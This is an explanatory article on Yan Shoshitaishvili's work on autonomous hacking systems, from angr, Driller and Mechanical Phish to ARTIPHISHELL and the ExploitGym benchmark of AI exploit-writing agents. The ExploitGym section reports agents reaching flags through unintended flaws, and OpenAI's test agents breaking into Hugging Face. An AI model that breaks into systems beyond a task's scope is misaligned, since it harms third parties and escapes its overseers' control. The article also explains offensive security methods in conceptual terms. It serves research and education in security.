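# Yan Shoshitaishvili on autonomous hacking systems and AI in computer security

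## Who Yan Shoshitaishvili is and what an autonomous hacking system does

Yan Shoshitaishvili is an associate professor at Arizona State University who builds programs that find, exploit and repair flaws in other software without human intervention. Researchers call such a program a cyber reasoning system, or CRS. In hacking contests he goes by Zardus.

His views on AI and hacking carry weight because he has worked on autonomous hacking systems both before and after large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code, became useful for security work. Mechanical Phish, the earlier system, came third in the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a machine-only contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. ARTIPHISHELL, which relies heavily on LLMs, finished fifth of seven in the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Teams built both systems, and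 he had a smaller role in ARTIPHISHELL.

### Career

Shoshitaishvili took his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, under Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel. The dblp bibliography page *Yan Shoshitaishvili* dates his thesis, *Building a Base for Cyber-autonomy*, to 2017. The thesis begins with the problem that software multiplies too quickly for the few people talented enough to analyse it by hand. In his first project, he looked for backdoors in internet-connected devices such as smart power meters. He and his collaborators then generalised the method into angr, an open-source framework for analysing compiled programs, and built Mechanical Phish on top of it. The contest Mechanical Phish competed in had persuaded him that full automation still had serious limits, so the last part of the thesis examines where to add human help.

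He moved to Arizona State the same year. In *Fixing the finding of faults* (Werner, 2022), he recalls his 2017 job interview there. Werner also reports that DARPA gave him a Young Faculty Award in 2022, worth $500,000 over two years, while he was still an assistant professor. His current university profile, Arizona State University's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, lists him at a higher rank. It also says that he created the hacking course pwn.college and advises the government through a council of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. His grants on the Arizona State University research portal include one for making symbolic execution practical (the technique is explained below) and one for a cyber reasoning system for digital health.

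He did almost all of this work with others. dblp lists roughly one hundred of his publications from 2012 to 2026, and his dissertation is the only one with him as sole author.

### Capture the flag and Shellphish

Much of his experience comes from capture the flag (CTF), a hacking contest in which players break into prepared programs to obtain secret strings called flags. In the simplest format, teams work through a board of puzzles. In the harder format, attack-defence, every team receives the same set of flawed network services and must keep its own copies running and safe while stealing flags from the other teams' copies. Players have to find a flaw, write an attack, fix the flaw in their own copy without breaking the service, and decide which service to work on next. A CRS has to do the same things, which is partly why a CTF team was well placed to build one.

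The team, Shellphish, was founded at UC Santa Barbara in 2005, according to the university's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025), or in 2004, according to the group's own abstract for a 2015 talk at the Chaos Computer Club congress. It won the CTF at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker conference, in 2005. One of the winners was about to start the second year of a doctorate, according to TaoSecurity's *Interview with Def Con CTF Winning Team Member Vika Felmetsger* (2005). The group has since grown to hundreds of people at Santa Barbara, Arizona State, Purdue and elsewhere.

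Shoshitaishvili joined Shellphish in 2009 and was captain from 2012 to 2017, according to the Order of the Overflow's *OOO Philosophy*; an earlier document by the same people dates the start of his captaincy to 2011. He led the team through the CGC. Arizona State now calls him "Captain Emeritus" and describes him as helping to guide the AIxCC effort, while UC Santa Barbara names Kruegel and Vigna as the professors guiding Shellphish. A large group built ARTIPHISHELL with him, so it is a poor measure of his individual contribution.

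### Running DEF CON CTF, 2018 to 2021

From 2018 to 2021 Shoshitaishvili helped organize DEF CON CTF rather than compete in it. The Order of the Overflow, a group he co-founded, hosted the contest and its qualifying rounds. In their bid to the conference, *The Order of the Overflow*, the group's leaders Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe called the event the "world championship" of the field and promised to change it slowly. They wanted to avoid a repeat of 2016, when machines played alongside the human teams. Because the machines could handle only DECREE, the CGC's stripped-down operating system, everyone had to switch to it for that one contest. According to the bid, resentment of the abrupt change kept players from adopting even the good parts of the platform.

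Organisers write the challenges and decide how teams win. Under the 2018 rules, described in the Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, stolen flags made up 40% of the score, defence 40% and "King of the Hill" problems 20%. In those problems, teams compete for the best solution instead of attacking one another. A team earned defence points when its service was not compromised in a round in which other teams' services were. In 2020 the group changed the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%.

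The scoring weights can decide a contest. In the Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) results, the team DEFKOR00T beat the Plaid Parliament of Pwning by 940 points to 914. Under the 2020 weights, the same performances would give both teams about 925 points, with DEFKOR00T ahead by about a twentieth of a point. The teams would have played differently under different rules, but a ranking in a hacking contest, between people or between machines, still depends partly on what the organisers chose to reward.

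The organisers also decide how much of the game to leave to automated tools. In 2018 they tested each patch before installing it, and for most services they capped the number of bytes a team could change. The Order of the Overflow wrote in the rules that it "frowns upon automated superman defenses", presumably meaning generic shields that would protect a service whether or not anyone had understood its flaw. Another problem was that teams would record an incoming attack from their network traffic and replay it against everyone else, often largely using software. The Order first withheld the recordings until a service was nearly finished. Then, according to its *DEF CON CTF 2020 was held Friday, August 7th through Sunday 9th* (2020), it let attackers use a "stealth port" whose traffic the victim never received, but each flag they took that way was worth half. Almost all the attacks that the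 organisers saw in the first half of the game went through that port. As a side effect, flaws that were hard to find but easy to exploit became extremely difficult to defend against, since victims could not learn of them from their own traffic.

Even so, the contest did not discourage all automation, and one 2020 challenge required it. Hume (2020), in *Reverse engineering an AI spaceship game at DEF CON CTF*, describes taking apart a program to learn the format of its neural network, building a network to fly a ship against the other teams' ships, and then exploiting a flaw in the program to make room for a bigger network.

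Shellphish kept competing during these years without the organisers, who were barred by policy from sharing anything with the team. It came last of 24 teams in 2018, tied for tenth in 2019 and came seventh in 2020.

### One small program

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn on an example. Suppose a server runs this program, written here in plain words:

```
read a message of 100 bytes
if the first four bytes are 5C A1 AB 1E:
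    copy the other 96 bytes into a space that holds 16
```

The copy is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the program do something its owner does not allow. The 80 bytes that do not fit overwrite whatever is next in memory, and the program crashes. An input with any other first four bytes causes no problem. An *exploit* is an input that uses the flaw to do harm. Here, it starts with the same four bytes, but the attacker has chosen the remaining 96 so that the overwritten memory redirects the processor to code the attacker wants to run. Attackers and contest players often have only the *binary*, the compiled form that a processor runs, which lacks the names and structure that make source code readable.

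*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. It works badly here because four bytes can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, and only one opens the gate. A fuzzer that guesses at random needs 2^32 tries on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days, and there is a 37% chance that it still won't have found the right value by then. Trying each value once, in order, cuts the average to about 25 days.

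Real fuzzers do better than blind guessing because they keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further. If the program checked its four bytes one at a time, each correct byte would reach new code, and a fuzzer varying the right byte would need about 256 tries for each, or roughly 1,000 in all, which would take one second. But when the program compares all four bytes at once, an input with three correct bytes reaches no new code, so the feedback does not help.

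In *symbolic execution*, the tool instead runs the program with unknowns in place of the message bytes. At the comparison, it splits the run into two paths and records the condition for each. The path to the faulty copy requires the first four unknowns to equal 5C, A1, AB and 1E. The tool passes that condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, and gets the answer almost at once. A person could have read this particular value straight out of the binary. The solver is more useful if the program first multiplies the number by three and adds seven, say, because it can work backwards through the arithmetic.

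Fuzzing is still useful because symbolic execution can't follow every path through a large program. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no checks has more than a billion paths, and a symbolic tool that follows them all will run out of memory or time. Solvers also fail on some conditions, such as a check on a cryptographic hash, which is designed to be hard to reverse. Each fuzzing run takes little computation, and fuzzing gets through ordinary code quickly, but it stalls at checks that few inputs pass. Symbolic execution is slow but can find inputs that pass some of those checks.

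Running code and reading it involve a related trade-off. Speaking of methods that run the program, Shoshitaishvili told Werner, "If they tell you there's a bug, there's definitely a bug." But these methods cover only the code that runs, which he said is usually 60% of the total. A tool that reads the example without running it can flag the oversized copy immediately, but it may not be able to determine whether any message ever reaches that line. On a large program, such tools produce many warnings about lines that no input can reach.

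Language models have given fuzzers other ways to get past such checks. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the AIxCC final based on the finalists' code and the organisers' records, found that six of the seven teams had models write starting inputs for their fuzzers. All six asked the model for a short Python script that produces the input rather than the input itself. Some teams, including Shellphish, also used a model when a fuzzer got stuck at a particular check. Shellphish and three others also used an older method, giving their fuzzers a dictionary of likely values to paste into inputs. A dictionary containing 5C A1 AB 1E would quickly get a fuzzer past the check in the example. Only one finalist, Team Atlanta, built fuzzers that mixed ordinary runs with symbolic ones.

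### The four jobs of a cyber reasoning system

*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) defines a cyber reasoning system (CRS) as a fully autonomous machine that can identify, exploit and patch vulnerabilities in binary code. Besides finding a flaw, proving that it can be exploited and repairing it, the system has to decide what to do next.

The machines of 2016 had to produce exploits, which *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and Borgolte, 2018) describes as the way a CRS proves that a vulnerability exists. AIxCC required less, since Zhang and colleagues explain that its "proof of vulnerability" was an input that triggers abnormal behaviour such as a crash. In the example, any message that begins with the right four bytes would be enough. Choosing the other 96 to take control is often the hardest part, but it earned nothing extra. The targets also changed,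 from binaries for DECREE in the CGC to real open-source projects in C and Java in AIxCC. A good AIxCC result is therefore weak evidence of whether the same system could carry out an attack.

Repair means removing the flaw while keeping the program working. Rejecting every message that starts with 5C A1 AB 1E would stop the crash in the example, but it would presumably also disable a feature somebody wanted. A better patch checks the length before copying. AIxCC gave up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof, on the reasoning that a working fix saves developers more effort. In its semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had also found its own proof. The organisers dropped that rule for the final because it penalised systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery.

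The system must also decide what to work on, which is less visible. After a day of fuzzing without a crash, it might hand the program to a solver, or give up and use the computing time on another program. When it finds a crash, it must estimate whether the crash is likely to lead to an exploit. In Mechanical Phish, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, one component proposed and prioritized tasks, and another chose which to run on the available machines. The system did not store its earlier decisions and reviewed all its results each time. Its builders chose this design to keep the directing software simple. ARTIPHISHELL had far more to direct. Zhang and colleagues count 53 components under a custom-built coordinating platform, whereas UC Santa Barbara reports more than sixty AI agents, meaning language models that work through a task in many steps using tools.

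Evidence on how well machines do these jobs comes from laboratory experiments, contests, and studies of people. Experiments can test one job at a time on a fixed set of programs. In a contest, a system has to do all the jobs at once under rules set by someone else. In the studies, researchers watch people do part of the work.

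## Laboratory experiments on finding and exploiting flaws

Shoshitaishvili's early experiments mostly used angr, his team's framework for analysing binaries. Before angr, research groups usually wrote their own tools and tested them on programs they chose themselves, so it was hard to tell whether one technique was better than another or just better implemented. With angr, researchers could run several techniques on the same programs and count the flaws each one found. ExploitGym, a 2026 test he co-wrote, evaluates AI agents instead of those techniques, but it still counts successes on a fixed set of flawed programs.

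### How angr analyses a binary

*(State of) The Art of War* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes how angr works. angr first loads the binary by reading the file, finding any libraries the program needs and laying everything out as it would sit in memory. It then translates the machine code into an intermediate language called VEX, which represents each effect of an instruction as a separate simple step. This translation lets the same analysis work on programs for different chips, such as an ARM chip in a camera and an Intel chip in a server.

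Next, angr maps the program's control flow, meaning which blocks of instructions can run after which. Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination, but some compute it as the program runs, for example by looking up a command in a table. For these, angr goes back a few blocks, symbolically executes the code from there to the jump, and solves for the possible destinations. If it finds fewer than 256, it adds them to the map. Otherwise the jump stays unresolved, and code reachable only through that jump may be missing from the map.

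For symbolic execution, angr keeps a snapshot of the program's registers, memory and open files, with unknowns in place of the input, and updates it block by block. It emulates the instructions instead of running them on the computer's own processor, which is far safer when the target is malware, according to Portland State University's *Symbolic Execution with angr*. Each operating system call needs a short Python function that imitates it. Linux has more than 300 such calls, while DECREE, the operating system of the CGC, has seven, so DECREE programs were much easier to model than ordinary ones.

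In the four-byte example, the snapshot would hold 100 unknown bytes. At the comparison, angr makes two copies of the snapshot, one for messages that start with 5C A1 AB 1E and one for all others. It follows the first copy to the faulty line and detects that message bytes have overwritten memory beyond the 16-byte space. It then passes the conditions it has collected to a constraint solver, Z3, which returns a message that crashes the program.

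### Comparing techniques on the same programs

The team rebuilt published techniques on top of angr. An exploit generator took a weekend, and Veritesting, a method that merges similar paths, took eight days. They then ran the flaw-finding techniques on 126 programs from the CGC's 2015 qualifying event, with a 24-hour limit. DARPA had written the programs for the contest and published their flaws.

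| Technique | Real flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution | 16 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution with path merging | 11 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 68 | 0 |
| Fuzzing helped by symbolic execution (Driller) | 77 | 0 |
| Static search for overlapping buffers | 27 | 130 |
| Symbolic execution of single functions | 25 | 346 |

Symbolic execution performed poorly, which surprised the researchers because, unlike a fuzzer, it can reason about a program. The flaws it found tended to lie on short paths. Path merging lets it go deeper, but each merge gives the solver a more complicated condition, and eventually the solver cannot finish in time. The versions with and without merging found 23 flaws in total, with partial overlap.

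The techniques in the last two rows can examine code without working out how to reach it, but this leads to false alarms. An analyst would have to check about 15 warnings from the single-function method for each real flaw. Neither technique produces an input that triggers the flaw, so an automatic system could not filter out false warnings by running the program.

A rebuilt technique may do worse than its inventors' own version. But all the techniques except the fuzzer shared over 90% of their code, so differences in programming skill are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

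### Driller

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Driller* that programs accept a wide range of values for most of their input but require exact values in a few places. Driller therefore fuzzes until it gets stuck at one of those places, uses angr to find the exact value, and resumes fuzzing. Shoshitaishvili was one of the paper's nine authors, and Mechanical Phish later used both Driller and angr.

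In the four-byte example, the fuzzer would send many messages that all fail the comparison. After the fuzzer makes a set number of attempts without reaching new code, Driller passes one of those messages to angr, which follows only that message's path. At the comparison, angr finds a branch that the fuzzer has never entered. It lets the message bytes vary again, solves for values that lead into that branch, and returns a message starting with 5C A1 AB 1E. That message would crash the example immediately. In a larger program, the fuzzer would keep the message and vary the remaining bytes to explore the new code.

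Driller works around path explosion, the runaway growth in paths that limits symbolic execution, by following a single path. Stephens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that reads 100 characters, counts the Bs and fails if there are exactly 25. Each character either is a B or is not, so symbolic execution from the start of the program doubles the number of paths 100 times, to 2^100, or about 10^30. A trace of one message meets the same 100 branches but stays on one path, so angr has at most 100 alternative branches to consider. The fuzzer can handle the counting because it sorts messages by how many Bs they contain and ignores where the Bs are.

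In the test on the 126 CGC programs, fuzzing alone crashed 68, symbolic execution alone crashed 16 and Driller crashed 77. Driller crashed every program that either of the others did, plus six that neither could. Its gain over fuzzing alone came from the 41 programs on which the fuzzer stalled. angr found new inputs for 13 of them, and the fuzzer went on to crash nine. Most of the 77 crashes were therefore due to AFL, the off-the-shelf fuzzer inside Driller. Driller also had 64 processor cores for angr that the fuzzing-only run lacked, but more cores would probably not have helped a fuzzer guess four-byte values.

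One of the six was a program that models electrical circuits. The fuzzer stalled after reaching only 58 blocks of instructions, because the program required one of two exact numbers as its first command. After angr supplied them, the fuzzer soon stalled at another check. After angr's second run, the fuzzer reached 271 more blocks. A third run produced the exact codes for certain circuit parts, and the fuzzer then found the flaw in the code that handles those parts. The process took about two and a quarter hours.

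The *Art of War* comparison reports the same counts for fuzzing and Driller on the same programs, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. They also describe the symbolic baseline differently. Stephens and colleagues write that their symbolic run, which found 16 crashes, already merged paths, whereas the comparison attributes 16 crashes to the version without merging and 23 to both versions together. Against the 23-crash baseline, Driller might have found fewer than six crashes that the other methods missed. The top team in the qualifying event also crashed 77 programs, but it worked under contest conditions, while Driller's builders could keep refining their tool.

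Combining the fuzzer with angr does not work well on some programs. Suppose a program requires a correct hash of a command and then checks the command itself in several stages. Almost any change the fuzzer makes to the command makes the hash incorrect, so the fuzzer does not help. Angr then has to explore the program alone, which leads to path explosion again.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Some flaws, such as a secret password that a camera's maker left in its software, are harder to recognise than a crash. In *Firmalice*, Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2015) define a device as having an authentication bypass if an attacker can determine, from its software or its output, an input that leads to an operation meant only for authorised users. An analyst must first specify the operation, such as showing video. Firmalice then isolates the code that leads to it, executes that code symbolically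 and solves for the input. The solver finds many solutions if the owner chose the password, since it could be almost anything, but only one if the password is built into the software, in which case Firmalice reports it.

The researchers tested Firmalice on a smart meter, a security camera and a printer, all of which had been publicly reported to contain backdoors. It found the camera's backdoor in about half an hour and the printer's in about twelve hours. It found none in the meter, and the researchers assumed that it had missed the flaw. After studying the software by hand and trying the attack on a real meter, they found that the hidden account worked only for someone who had already logged in with valid credentials. The person who had reported the backdoor confirmed that they had misread his report. Firmalice raised no false alarms in these tests, but three devices are too few to estimate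 its false alarm rate. It would miss a backdoor that stores only a hash of its password, or one that accepts any of several passwords.

In *BootStomp*, Redini, Machiry and colleagues (2017) studied bootloaders, the code that starts a phone and is supposed to check that its operating system is genuine. They looked for flaws that would let an attacker who already controlled the operating system take over the bootloader or defeat its security features. Such an attacker can write to the phone's storage, which the bootloader reads at the next start. BootStomp uses static analysis and symbolic execution to trace data from such sources to places where it could do harm. The team tested five bootloaders, one each for HiSilicon, NVIDIA and MediaTek chips and an old and a new one for Qualcomm chips, according to an article on the vulnerability database Vulners. They found six new flaws, five of which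 the manufacturers confirmed, according to the abstract quoted in Security Affairs' *Boffins found multiple flaws in Mobile Bootloaders using custom tool BootStomp*. BootStomp also found a known flaw in the old Qualcomm bootloader. Cyber Defense eMagazine (2017) reports that the tool flagged 36 suspicious paths. Several paths can lead to the same flaw, so if each of the seven flaws accounts for at least one path, at most 29 were false alarms.

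### From a crash to an exploit

The *Art of War* comparison also tested automated exploit generation. The method took a crashing input, retraced its path symbolically and checked whether the attacker's bytes controlled what the processor would run next. If they did, a solver looked for bytes that would make the processor run the attacker's code. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried this on all 126 programs, using DARPA's crashing inputs where they had found none, and produced exploits for only four. They could adapt two of these to get past a standard defence.

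Many of the crashes were useless to an attacker, since the qualifying event had required only crashes. The method also failed on some programs because it followed only the path of the original crash, and that path had already fixed the values of the bytes that the solver needed to change. A different path might have worked, but the method could not search for one.

Many programs rely on the same memory allocator, the component that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. Attackers often exploit a flaw by corrupting the allocator's own records. *HeapHopper* (Eckert, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), which Shoshitaishvili co-wrote, uses bounded model checking to test whether an allocator can be misused in this way. It symbolically executes the possible sequences of allocator operations and memory errors up to a fixed length, and checks for forbidden results such as two blocks in use that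 overlap. The researchers found that a new cache had significantly weakened the security of the allocator used by most Linux distributions. They also used HeapHopper to replace an ineffective defence with one that worked. Finding no problem would have been weaker evidence, because a longer sequence might still succeed.

### ExploitGym

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave AI agents much the same task as the 2016 exploit generator, which was to turn an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit. Shoshitaishvili is one of 16 authors. Some of the others work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are among those tested, though the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method. The benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers, and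 193 in the Linux kernel. The agents also get the source code and a description of the flaw, which the 2016 generator did not have.

Each target holds a randomly generated flag that an agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. Because the agent may have captured the flag through some other flaw, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned vulnerability. The main results, from May 2026, are for a single attempt of up to two hours with standard defences switched off.

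| Model | Flags captured by any route | Solved through the assigned flaw | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

Four other models solved between 4 and 15 tasks each, and none of those solutions survived the defences.

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks under the official rule but by only 16 if any route to the flag counts. In the kernel, where the researchers consider exploitation hardest, GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks and Mythos Preview 12. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude-based judge scored its attempts, while two judges scored GPT-5.5's and human reviewers settled disagreements. When the researchers checked the judges against human experts on 58 attempts, the Claude-based judge made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that had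 used an unrelated flaw. Such mistakes could have raised Mythos Preview's total slightly.

Switching on defences such as randomised memory layout cut Mythos Preview's successes by 71% and GPT-5.5's by 82%. In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 began with an input that crashed only the debug build and caused a harmless error in the normal build. It still ran its own code on the normal build, but failed once the defences were on.

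In other ways, the scores understate what the models could do. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, and all the runs together solved 239. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even a perfect agent might not solve them all. Newer models would probably do better. Ordinary users, though, would face safety filters, which the companies had switched off for the main tests. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

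Wang and colleagues blocked the agents from most of the internet, partly to stop them looking up answers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own agents on ExploitGym when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Experiments on a fixed set of programs can show which method works best on that set, but they are a weaker guide to unfamiliar targets. ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android, and its agents do not have to find the flaws they exploit. The agents also face no live defender, and they can reset the target and try again. On a real network, repeated crashes might alert someone who could fix the flaw or cut off the attacker.

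## Competitions between machines, 2016 and 2025

In a contest, a cyber reasoning system must run for hours or days, and its builders cannot step in when something breaks. The laboratory experiments did not test whether a system could run unattended in this way. In both contests that Shellphish entered, ordinary software failures and the scoring rules strongly influenced the ranking.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge final

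More than 100 teams entered the qualifying event of the CGC, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Shellphish built its qualifying system in two and a half weeks. DARPA then gave the team $750,000 to build a machine for the final. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), written for the hacker magazine Phrack, describes the rules, the machine and its mistakes.

The final was an attack-defence CTF with no human players. The organisers released 82 small network services, all written for DECREE, over 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. Up to 30 services were in play at once. Every system received the same binaries and could submit exploits against its rivals' copies and patches for its own. DARPA ran the exploits and installed the patches. Rivals could download a patched binary and look for a way around the patch.

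For each service in each round, a system's score was the product of three numbers:

```
points = availability × security × attack
```

The availability score ranged from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke the service or added more than 5% to its running time or memory use. The security score was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if any did. The attack score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the system successfully exploited. An untouched service therefore earned 200 points a round, or 400 if its owner was also exploiting all six rivals. A service under successful attack earned 100 if its owner had no working exploit.

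Installing a patch took the service offline for one round, which cut its availability to zero. A team that patched before any attack therefore lost about 200 points, and it made up the loss only if the patch prevented two rounds of successful attack.

### How Mechanical Phish worked

Mechanical Phish found crashes with Driller, the combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution from the laboratory tests. The team adapted it for the contest by having the fuzzer supply the same number whenever a service requested a random one, so that a given input always took the same path. The system also took starting inputs from recorded game traffic, since rivals' attacks might already reach the faulty code.

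To turn a crash into an exploit, the system had to meet one of two conditions. It could make the service crash with chosen values in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and in one other register. Or it could read four consecutive bytes of secret data. Three tools worked on this:

- PovFuzzer changed the crashing input one byte at a time and watched which bytes ended up in the registers. It was fast, but it failed if the program did complicated arithmetic on the bytes.
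- Rex retraced the crash symbolically with angr and tried a list of standard exploitation techniques.
- Colorguard looked for inputs that made a service print secret data without crashing.

Patcherex, the patching tool, added the same general defences to every binary rather than repairing individual flaws. The team had planned targeted repairs but lacked the people to finish them, and it feared having to patch the same service repeatedly. One defence protected return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function ends. An overflow like the one in the four-byte example can replace such an address with the attacker's. Patcherex scrambled each stored address with a random number and unscrambled it before use, so an attacker's address would come out as nonsense. The overflow remained and could still crash the service, but it was harder to exploit.

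These defences took time to run, so Patcherex removed wasteful instructions elsewhere in the binary. According to Team Shellphish, the patched services often ran as fast as the originals. Patcherex also inserted code to disrupt rivals' analysis tools, and a backdoor that Mechanical Phish could use if a rival copied one of its patched binaries.

A component called Scriba selected what to submit. It sent exploits as soon as they were ready. In a service's second round, it submitted a patch immediately if no exploit was ready. If one was ready, it held the patch for one round so that the exploit could run first. If the patched service performed too badly, Scriba restored the original and never patched that service again.

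### Why it came third

Mechanical Phish scored 254,452 points, behind ForAllSecure's Mayhem with 270,042 and TECHx's Xandra with 262,036. Mechanical Phish was the strongest attacker, capturing 402 flags and exploiting 15 services. Rivals captured flags from it on 12 services, fewer services than for any other system.

Mechanical Phish lost most through its patching strategy. Its team had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifying event. In the final, even the system with the weakest defence lost flags on only 18 of the 82 services. Mechanical Phish submitted 107 patched binaries and lost about 17,000 points from the downtime alone, more than the gap between its score and Mayhem's.

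Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. The team had dropped thorough testing of patches before submission because fewer than 2% had failed in either way in tests on older contest programs.

Afterwards the team recalculated its score under other strategies.

| Strategy | Score | Place |
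|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly every service (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | First |
| Connect and do nothing | 255,678 | Third |

Mechanical Phish's first place in the table is doubtful. It depends on a lead of about 1,500 points over Mayhem's actual score, but with fewer patches Mechanical Phish would have been easier to attack, and successful attacks would have raised its rivals' scores.

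Doing nothing would have worked well because a service that nobody attacked earned 200 points a round. Mayhem also benefited from this, winning even though it was offline for most of the second half of the game.

Several bugs held Mechanical Phish back. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a stray check made PovFuzzer reject every service that consisted of several binaries. Another bug made the system download all the recorded traffic every minute, and after round 15 it could no longer analyse any. A timing error made it submit different patches for the same service in successive rounds, and each patch caused another round of downtime. The team had not joined the components together until the last minute.

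DARPA's measurements were also uneven. In the first round of a service, before anyone could have patched it, all teams ran identical binaries, but Shellphish's availability averaged 98.2% and the luckiest team's averaged 99.9%. By a simple proportional estimate, Shellphish would have scored about 4,200 more points with 99.9% availability, which would not have been enough for second place.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

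The semifinal of AIxCC in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, each of which received $2 million. DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. The systems in the final tried to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, rather than attack one another as the 2016 systems had.

Zhang and colleagues report that the systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on 53 versions of such projects. Five did not count towards the score. Of the other 48, 40 contained a total of 63 inserted flaws, and eight had none and tested only whether a system could find flaws nobody knew about. The organisers wrote most of the inserted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not rely on memorised answers. The systems had to search a whole project in 16 of the 48 tasks and examine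 a recent change to the code in the other 32.

Each scored project came with harnesses, small programs that pass input to one part of the software so that a fuzzer can test it. Besides points for proofs and patches, a system could earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was genuine. It could earn up to seven more for correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to one flaw, but those points were deducted instead if a link was wrong. Proofs, patches and judgements steadily lost value, falling to half by the deadline.

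The organisers also penalised inaccuracy. They multiplied a system's score for each project by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions on that project that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost about 0.01% of its points, one that was right half the time lost about 6%, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost about 32%.

### How ARTIPHISHELL worked

Shoshitaishvili helped guide the development of ARTIPHISHELL, which used language models at every stage but also kept many older techniques, as Zhang and colleagues show in their comparison of the finalists.

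ARTIPHISHELL's fuzzers ran in parallel and began with inputs collected before the contest. Language models wrote more starting inputs, wrote grammars describing the input format a program accepts, and annotated the source code to define what counted as progress for the fuzzer. Conventional program analysis produced the dictionaries of useful values. When a fuzzer got stuck, ARTIPHISHELL used a language model, whereas Driller had used symbolic execution.

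A separate process started from the code. Language models and conventional analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep each rated how suspicious parts of the code looked, and a weighted vote combined the ratings. An AI agent with a debugger then tried to write an input that reached the suspicious code, and then one that triggered the flaw. It passed its attempts to the fuzzers, which could vary a near miss until it worked. The fuzzers also gave the agent inputs that reached the right code without causing a crash.

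To repair a bug, ARTIPHISHELL first looked for the cause of the crash. One component used an AI agent, while another ranked possible causes by combining crash statistics, stack traces and analyser warnings, without a language model. Two programs then wrote patches. The first was an agent that could explore the code over many steps, and the second made a single request to a language model after program analysis had selected the relevant code. ARTIPHISHELL built each patched project, ran its tests, replayed up to 20 crashing inputs, had a language model criticise the patch, and fuzzed the result for five minutes.

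It then waited at least an hour before submitting, in case one patch fixed several crashes. Under the scoring formula, an hour's delay lowered a patch's score by only half a point out of six on a six-hour task and a quarter of a point on a twelve-hour task.

Shellphish's ARTIPHISHELL finished fifth of seven with 135.9 points. It earned 54.3 for patches, 47.8 for proofs, 25.3 for links and 8.5 for judging warnings, and lost 0.1 for inaccuracy. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, scored 392.8. Shellphish spent about $54,900 on computing and $2,900 on language models, a tenth of what Team Atlanta spent on them.

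### What decided the 2025 final

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. Patching may have risen partly because the rules changed, since systems in the final no longer needed their own proof to score for a patch. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had inserted, and 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12.

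DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, not per flaw found. The spending that Zhang and colleagues list for the seven teams totals about $355,000, or roughly $6,600 for each inserted flaw that at least one team found. This overestimates what a single system would spend per flaw, because several teams often paid to find the same one. ARTIPHISHELL's points for proofs imply that it proved at least 24 flaws, so it spent an average of at most about $2,400 on each, including the cost of its patches.

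Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. The second-placed system showed no activity after the third phase, and the third-placed system showed none after the fourth, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end. Another finalist, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed because it ran out of resources.

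Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find or patch. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the harnesses that could reach the flaws, and it found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33 when they gave it an input that triggered each flaw. The conditions were easier than the contest's, but they think a system that applied these basic methods reliably would have come in the top three.

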